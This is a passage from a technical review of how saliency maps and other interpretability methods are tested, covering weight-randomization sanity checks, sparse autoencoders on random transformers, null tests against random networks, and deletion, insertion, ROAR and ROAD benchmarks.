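Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps of one photograph, a junco (a small songbird) remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The rank correlation between the original and randomized maps stayed high for the magnitudes of the scores, but the correlation for the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

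Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a baseline. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the baseline is black. If the average gradients in the trained network are 3, −1, 2 and 2, the map is (0, 0, 1, 2). If a random network's average gradients are −2, 4, −3 and 1, its map is (0, 0, −1.5, 1). When the maps are displayed as absolute values, both show a bright stroke on a black background because the input does.

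In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made the broader claim that random networks produce maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that for integrated gradients the quantitative similarity was an artefact. About 80 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST picture are black, and with a black baseline those pixels score exactly zero for every network. Two unrelated sets of magnitudes that share this many zeros have a rank correlation of about 0.98.

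Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation of magnitudes dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to bright pixels getting larger scores, since multiplying the same digits by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

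*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* followed a few months later and included the signed correlation, so the two sides now agree on the numbers but disagree about what a person sees in the maps. The usual display rescales every map to the same range, which hides that a random network's scores add up to almost zero. Adebayo and colleagues contend that such properties do not affect how people perceive the map. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores in separate colours, but concede that researchers still need to find out how viewers interpret the difference. They also say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

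Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out. On Inception, the maps without it looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the usual maps. Without the multiplication, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

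Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. For sentences such as "it is such a fantastic movie", the maps changed under randomization with or without the multiplication, and the median similarity to the original map was close to zero. Text may be a fairer test, since a word's vector has no visible outline that could appear in the map. But part of the contrast arises because they scored each word by adding up the signed scores of all the entries in its vector, so random positive and negative values largely cancelled. In the image experiments, each pixel kept its own score.

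### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a classical image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. The maps closest to it by SSIM came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also barely changed under randomization.

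The comparison is a reason to be cautious about judging maps by eye. An edge detector highlights a bird's outline, and a viewer who already expects the classifier to look at the bird will take this as confirmation.

To explain where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer. The network slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the picture, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is a sum of filter weights, one for each nearby unit that is on. The pixel's brightness affects the gradient only by changing which units are on.

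A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Let the unit at position i compute ReLU(−2·x_{i−1} + x_i + 2·x_{i+1}), and let a_i be 1 if that unit is on and 0 if it is off. Each pixel feeds three units, so the gradient of the total is

∂f/∂x_i = 2·a_{i−1} + a_i − 2·a_{i+1}

Suppose the row drops from brightness 5 to brightness 1 in the middle and continues unchanged at both ends.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
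|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The bright and dark regions get the same score because all the units there are on. Only the four pixels around the drop stand out, even though the network is untrained. With this filter, a rise from 1 to 5 would leave every unit on and would not show in the map, but it would show with the mirror-image filter. A layer with many random filters would therefore probably mark both rises and drops.

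This analysis is limited because it applies to the plain gradient, which did not keep the outline of the bird in Inception v3 when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to stacked layers. The proof by Nie and colleagues better explains the difference between the gradient and guided backpropagation in deep networks.

### Whether the task decides the result

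Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a random network and a trained one might produce similar maps because only one thing in the picture is worth highlighting. An MNIST picture, for example, contains only a digit. If even a random network responds mostly to the digit, both maps should show it, and their similarity does not indicate a flaw in the method. ImageNet photographs may have the same effect because they often show one centred object.

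In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it influences both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M_t) is the map of picture x for a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that a picture like x came from task t. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect included only the ordinary tasks in this sum.

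Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the right map is known and differs from the obvious one. In one, a network was trained to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to classify the digit and another to classify which shape, if any, had been added, both with 99 per cent accuracy.

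In a harder version, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into one image. Five classes, including espresso, determined the label, and the other five were distractions. After fine-tuning, an 18-layer ResNet reached about 77 per cent accuracy. In the examples they show, its maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random ResNet and from one without the fine-tuning highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both passed the test on all these tasks.

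This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on the trained weights, but it leaves open which weights they depend on. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones, on tasks designed so that the early layers of the two would differ. They did not repeat the cascade, in which the early layers stay trained and only the later ones become random. Their results are therefore consistent with Sixt and colleagues' finding that such maps depend on early layers but very little on late ones. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, from selected examples.

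The original problem also remains for an ordinary photograph of one object. Guided backpropagation would produce much the same map of it if the network had learned nothing, regardless of how the method performs on pairs of photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that a test both methods can pass is too weak a basis for choosing between them.

### What top-down randomization preserves

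Binder and colleagues object to using the test as a ranking, in which the map that changes most wins. Part of their argument concerns SSIM. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Noise has no covariance with anything. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, identical patches get a value of 1, and unrelated noise gets about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would thus score nearly perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which could explain part of their good results.

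The rest of the argument is about how much randomizing the top layers changes a network. Many networks have residual connections, which copy values past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a 34-layer ResNet and found that the logits of all 1,000 classes before and after were clearly correlated. Since the output had changed only in part, they argue, a faithful map should also change only in part. This was true of the LRP map. The relevance that travelled through the copied values stayed almost the same, while the smaller amount that went through the randomized layer changed a great deal.

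Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the layers above them are randomized. Suppose a new unit is connected by random weights to two equally large groups of hidden units, and the values in one group are at least ten times those in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than about 3 per cent. So the places in a photograph where the last trained layer responds strongly will probably dominate the output, whatever the weights above. With a hundred weak units for every strong one, the limit rises to 25 per cent. Binder and colleagues prove this only for a single unit and rely on examples for whole networks.

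These are good reasons not to expect a completely new map when only the top of a network is random, but they do not explain the X-ray case, where every layer had random weights, so no trained feature could have survived. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, and recommend using the test only to detect whether there is any effect. They write in the published version of their paper that the test "can be overinterpreted".

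Two of these researchers later helped revise the test. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) randomized networks from the bottom up, so that no trained features reached the upper layers. They also averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing the maps. As expected, the gradient methods did worse, while guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP scored about the same as before. But the largest gap between methods only fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer ResNet. Noise therefore seems to account for only a small part of the difference, unless much of the noise survived the averaging.

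Their other revision drops the comparison of maps. It measures how evenly the scores in a map spread over a set of value ranges, a quantity called entropy (H), and calculates how much this rises when the whole network becomes random:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Across four combinations of network and data set, none of the ten methods was consistently the best. However, the measure counts how often each score occurs and ignores where. If a map changes from (9, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 9), it highlights a different pixel, but its entropy is the same, so the method gets a zero. The revised test therefore detects whether a map becomes more like noise, rather than whether it depends on the weights.

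### What a pass or a failure implies about internal structure

A program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and printed the noise would pass every version of the test that compares maps, though its output would describe nothing. The gradient passes for a better reason, because it is a property of the function the network computes. But exchanging network A for network B, which has different hidden units, would not change the gradient map. A pass therefore shows that a map depends on the weights in some way, and randomizing the weights is such a drastic change that it will reveal almost any dependence.

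A failure can be more informative, provided the objections about tasks and signs don't apply to it. If a map stays the same when every weight is random, it cannot be evidence of anything the network learned, including the features in its hidden units. The map may still reflect the architecture, though few people use saliency maps to learn about untrained networks. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained convolutional networks already respond to images in useful ways, and that other researchers have used them to remove noise from pictures.

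An integrated gradients map that leaves out the signs of the attributions discards most of the information the method gives about the network's weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Methods for finding features inside a network need the same control. One of the most popular is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to a feature the network uses. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights.

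The experiment used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The third had the same replacement everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. As a further control, the trained model received a fresh random vector for each token every time it occurred.

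A common automated procedure scored the dictionary items. A language model reads passages that activate an item and describes what they have in common. It is then given other passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether those tokens activate the item. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

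The control suggests why a random transformer can look interpretable. In an ordinary random model, the word "river" has the same vector every time. Random layers transform that vector but keep it distinguishable from others, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that responds to "river", and another language model can easily describe that feature. In the control, the vector changes at every occurrence, so no feature can track the word.

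Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the standard scores don't capture, in how widely each item's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was mostly lower and did not grow, so their items tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. The results show that a high average score is poor evidence of learned features, but the researchers do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They mention earlier work on chess-playing transformers, in which autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

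In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In some versions they fixed the dictionary items at random directions, and in others they fixed the part that decides which items respond. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did slightly better at targeted edits of the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

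One of these versions is only partly random. Training could move each item as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction that turns this far can pick up a lot of learned information. The versions with completely fixed parts are the stricter control, although training still adjusted the other half of the autoencoder.

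### Testing findings against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, in which some brain regions appeared to respond to the emotions shown. They tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some came out positive by chance.

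The paper reproduces the effect with a BERT whose weights are all random. It averages the activations for each of 300 film reviews over the words and correlates their main components with whether the review was positive. Several components in several layers pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicts the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the chance correlations. The probe is a harder problem because its success isn't due to chance. Even a random network's activations preserve information about which words a review contains, and some words reveal the sentiment.

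*The Dead Salmons* therefore proposes comparing each finding with the same analysis of many random networks. A researcher calculates a score T for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a small number of networks can be enough for a single test.

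In three demonstrations, each with 100 random networks, this control removed or shrank familiar results:

| Probe | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, BERT | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Location of named places, Pythia-160m | Every layer far better | The last layers clearly better |

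For the place names, the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random blocks reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, while the trained blocks preserved or slightly improved it. The comparison separates what the later layers compute from what the embeddings already contain. The paper stresses that this does not mean the other layers lack the information.

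The paper overstates its case in saying that no such artefacts can remain with fully random weights. At a threshold of 0.05, about one random network in twenty will still pass the test. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers also makes a false positive more likely, as the many tests did in the salmon study. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 12, but a p-value that small requires at least 239 random networks.

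The proposal is also hard to apply to saliency maps, for which the paper suggests using the correlation between a map's scores and the real effects of changing the inputs. But a good method should describe a random network correctly too. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change in any network, trained or not, so the random networks would score as well as the trained one and the p-value would be close to 1. It would therefore fail the test because it is accurate for all the networks. The test makes sense only when the score measures something that training is supposed to have produced, such as a feature or a mechanism. Even then, ruling out chance does not leave a single explanation, because several circuits can account for the same behaviour.

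*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) builds such controls into the measurement. It sets nine checks that researchers must run on each new combination of prompts and model before interpreting the model's neurons. Two are null tests, and according to the paper, nobody should interpret a result that fails either one. The other seven measure how much the result depends on factors such as the number and length of the prompts. The checks test the measuring instrument rather than what the model has learned, so a result that passes could still reflect structure that was there before training.

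## Experiments that remove the highlighted inputs

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. One check is to remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the output changes. If the network relied on them, removing them should lower the predicted probability more than removing other pixels would.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave this check the form most researchers now use. In the deletion test, a program replaces pixels with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and records the class probability after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a smaller area counts as better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area counts as better.

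Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into quarters, one of which contains the face. One saliency map ranks that quarter first, and another ranks all four in the reverse order.

| Share of picture removed | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog", face removed first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "dog", face removed last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

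The area under the curve between two neighbouring points is their average multiplied by the step width, 0.25. The first curve has an area of 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30 and the second has 0.70, so the map that ranks the face first gets the better deletion score. For the same map, insertion gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which is the second curve in reverse, because adding only the face produces the same picture as removing everything else. With the same filler, an insertion score is therefore the deletion score of the reversed ranking. Schinagl and colleagues point out that both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, not on the actual values in the map.

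Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that does not rely on human opinion about where the evidence should be. A network may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road would then be right, but it would count as wrong when compared with a hand-drawn box around the car.

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" replaces deleted pixels with a constant colour, but inserts pixels into a blurred copy of the picture. The paper uses a blurred copy for insertion because a classifier might mistake an oval patch of pixels on a blank canvas for a balloon, and blurring reduces this risk. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

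Both tests are still standard. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to a model that describes images in words. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) use them in *SVD-Fusion CAM* to assess a refinement of Grad-CAM, but concede that the tests are imperfect because they feed the model inputs unlike any it has seen.

### Retraining after removal

The unfamiliar inputs are the main flaw. When half the pixels are grey, the probability may fall because the network has lost evidence, or because it was never trained on such pictures. (If one reads a logit as a log density, as Srinivas and Fleuret do, the fall in the logit is the log of a density ratio and shows only how much less typical of its class the damaged picture is.)

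Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task.

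Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network after every removal. They computed a map for each training and test picture, replaced the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels, and trained five new networks from scratch on the result. A better map should lower the new networks' accuracy more. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. They ran the tests on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species).

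| Accuracy after removing the top 90 per cent | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

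The three basic methods did worse than chance. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, although their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of the random ranking at 10 per cent. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On Food-101, removing the 90 per cent of pixels that it ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 84.5 to 83.1 per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than chance. They also use noisy copies of the picture, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

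The basic methods did badly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the signed scores, which puts a pixel with a strongly negative gradient at the bottom of the list. When they squared the scores first, all three methods did slightly better than chance. The often-repeated finding that gradients are no better than random therefore applies to signed rankings, but many published maps, including those of Simonyan and colleagues, plot magnitudes.

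Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

The drawback of retraining is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the map. If two inputs contain the same information and the original network uses only one, a correct map will highlight that one. ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the other, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a drop in accuracy until all the copies are gone. Networks retrained on a random tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph still reach 63.5 per cent accuracy, so redundancy in photographs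 must be considerable. ROAR scores may therefore reflect where information lies in the data set more than which inputs the original network used.

### Masks that give away the class

Removing pixels also leaves a patch with a visible shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task in which a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object and ROAR greys it out, but the new network can still find the answer from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

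They separate the two sources of information with an identity, where C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels, x′ the altered picture, and I the information that one quantity gives about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the part of the mask's information that the filler hides, which is zero if the missing pixels are identifiable. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full pictures.

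Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four directly adjacent pixels and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If a neighbour is also missing, the program solves for both values together.

Rong and colleagues compared how eight methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were. With a fixed filler and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filler, the correlation was 0.61, and skipping retraining made little difference. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cuts computing time to about 1 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

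The new filler also changed the ranking of methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients moved from last place to first among four versions. The VarGrad version, which had done very well in the experiments of Hooker and colleagues, came last. Agreement between the two removal orders is desirable, but it doesn't show that the shared ranking is correct.

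Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both benchmarks. They removed 90 per cent of each image in a bird dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 62 per cent with scattered pixels removed and 5 per cent with a rectangle removed. By ROAR's standard the random rectangle is an excellent explanation, even though it contains no information about any network.

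Maps that mark compact areas should therefore score well whatever their source. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring existing maps, a step that cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across methods, a simple measure of blurriness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. This may explain much of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues observed tended to remove whole objects.

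Their proof that a worse map can score better uses pictures with two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and a label equal to the first pixel. Half the maps rank the first pixel higher and half the second, depending on the model. After ROAR sets the top-ranked pixel to 0, a new classifier can still reach 75 per cent accuracy, because half the pictures keep the informative pixel. If all the maps are replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, accuracy falls to 50 per cent. This is a better ROAR score, even though the new map contains no information about the models.

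### Feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the two ends of a ranking directly. Their measure, DiffROAR, trains one network on pictures that keep only the top k per cent of pixels and another on pictures that keep only the bottom k per cent:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top pixels − accuracy with the bottom pixels

A random ranking scores zero on average. Ranking pixels by gradient magnitude scored above zero for a small fully connected network trained on house numbers, and about zero for one trained on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever less than 40 per cent of the pixels remained, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

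The mask's shape could have influenced these results, since Shah and colleagues set the missing pixels to zero. In their next experiment, they avoided this problem by computing the maps from unmasked images. Each BlockMNIST picture has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless pattern of lines. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Trained networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions. But their gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

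When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one picture also marks places where the evidence appears in other pictures, and named this *feature leakage*.

A simpler data set shows how it can arise. Each input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the label. A network that adds up the first five numbers is always right, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions for every input. Shah and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, a classifier with equal gradients at all five positions is among the classifiers with the widest margin between the classes. Training tends towards a widest-margin classifier if it converges. In practice, a network with 10,000 hidden units spread its gradient equally over the five positions.

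Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to cause the most error, largely removed the leakage. The resulting networks' gradients marked only the digit in BlockMNIST, and their DiffROAR scores were positive on all four ordinary data sets.

Leakage is a fault only if one expects the map to show which pixels determined the output for this picture. As a gradient, the map is correct, since a small change at any of the five positions would change the output. It also shows that the network responds to evidence at the other positions, which a map of the digit alone would not show. In the network that adds up five numbers, the leaked map is the list of weights.

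### Different tests, different winners

Changing only the filler can change which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods with various fillers and found that the ranking changed with the filler. They prove that this happens even for a weighted sum such as f(x) = 3·x1 + x2, where the gradient and gradient × input both describe the weights correctly. At (1, 4), setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 4, so gradient × input gives the right order. If the filler adds random noise instead, adding the same amount to x1 changes the output three times as much as adding it to x2, so the plain gradient gives the right order.

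Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues distrust them because 80 per cent of an insertion score accumulates while the picture is still very unlike the training data. They found no existing filler that both removed information well and kept the pictures similar to the training data. Their own filler, a picture optimised to make the features in the network's last hidden layer zero, balances the two aims better.

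The choice of filler can even reverse comparisons between kinds of network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports that, on maps of defective silicon wafers, a small vision transformer led with a deletion score of 0.221 when the filler was zero but lost its lead with a score of 0.693 when the filler was a blur. Zero is the natural filler for these maps because it encodes background, but ordinary photographs have no equivalent value.

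Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. When they replaced patches with a black far darker than anything in the scans, a random ranking had a deletion score of 0.355 and the six attribution methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. The black filler disrupted the network's output so much that the order in which patches were removed no longer mattered. When they blocked attention to the patches, so that the network computed without them, the random ranking scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336. The best-scoring method also varied between Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout, but their margins of error overlapped every time.

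Poolpol and colleagues also examined the choice of class. Plain attention rollout ignores the class, so comparing it with a map for "malignant" puts it at a disadvantage. Rollout scored 0.413, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. When they averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes, its score rose to 0.475, worse than rollout's. The averaged version also used the magnitudes of the gradients, which may explain part of the change. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, and the results come from 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

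The granularity of a map also affects its deletion and insertion scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the size of the grid on which one method computes its attributions. Finer grids gave sharper maps and better deletion scores but worse insertion scores. The two scores also ranked methods very differently in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested nine methods on bird photographs. Grad-CAM had the best deletion score but only the sixth-best insertion score, and the method with the second-best deletion score came last on insertion.

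Some of this disagreement follows from how the measures are defined. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations differently. One, sufficiency, is the drop in the prediction when only the selected inputs remain, and should be small. Another, comprehensiveness, is the drop when those inputs are removed, and should be large. Suppose a model calls a review negative if it contains "awful" or "dull", and a review contains both. An explanation that selects only "awful" has perfect sufficiency, because that word alone is enough for a negative prediction. It also has the worst possible comprehensiveness, because "dull" keeps the prediction negative after "awful" is removed.

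The third measure, *infidelity*, is the average squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that each way of altering the input defines a different version of the measure. For network A at (2, 1), the gradient map (0, 2) is exact for tiny changes but fails to predict the drop of 1 when x1 goes to zero. A map of (0.5, 2) predicts that drop correctly but is wrong about tiny changes to x1.

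A score depends on the network as well as the map. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained nearly identical networks with different objectives and found that Grad-CAM maps tended to be more faithful when training had given pictures of the same class similar representations. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared convolutional networks and transformers, and found correlations close to zero between scores and the effects of covering parts of the picture. The paper attributes this to noise in the measure, and suggests filling the covered parts more realistically or using different kinds of evidence.

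### A perfect score and the route inside

Some researchers now optimise the scores directly, as Schinagl and colleagues do with their trained explainer. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) maximises the insertion area minus the deletion area. A map optimised this way will do well on the test, but its score is no longer independent evidence that it is faithful. Optimisation can also find stray pixels that disrupt the network's output without being evidence for anything. Schinagl and colleagues train on whole regions partly to limit these "pixel-level shortcut artifacts".

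Even without these problems, deletion and insertion use only the network's outputs, so a map gets the same score on any two networks that compute the same function. At (2, 1), setting x2 to zero first lowers the output of both network A and network B from 2 to 0, while setting x1 to zero first lowers it only to 1. A map that ranks x2 first therefore gets the best possible deletion score for both networks. The score does not show that A's output comes through its hidden units and B's through a direct connection.

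Petsiuk and colleagues introduced a method called RISE along with the tests. It covers a photograph with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the network assigns to the masked photograph. RISE uses no gradients, weights or hidden values, yet it matched or beat methods that do on these tests. A map can therefore score well without containing any information about the network's interior beyond its effect on the outputs.

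With a suitable filler, a good deletion score is evidence that the prediction depends on the highlighted inputs, which is often what a doctor or an engineer wants to know. A difference in scores between two networks does not establish that they represent the inputs differently. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared two transformers that identify birds, one of which had first learned to write captions. Masking the highlighted patches lowered the captioning network's confidence more, and they count this among the signs that captions had changed how it represents birds. They may be right, and that network's maps also matched the annotated bird parts better. But the masking test recorded only the final probability, which would also fall faster if the two networks had the same features and the captioning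 network's final layer responded to them more steeply.

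## Tests on models whose shortcuts are known

In removal tests, researchers infer what a network relies on from changes in its output. They can check a map more directly if they already know that the network relies on a shortcut, an input cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The map should then highlight that cue. Some shortcuts arise by accident, and researchers plant others on purpose.

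### The horse classifier

The best case for saliency maps comes from a shortcut that they helped to expose. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. The classifier recognised horses about as well as a deep network did, with an average precision of 80.5 per cent against 81.6. But in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps of some horse photographs, most of the relevance was on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

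To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network.

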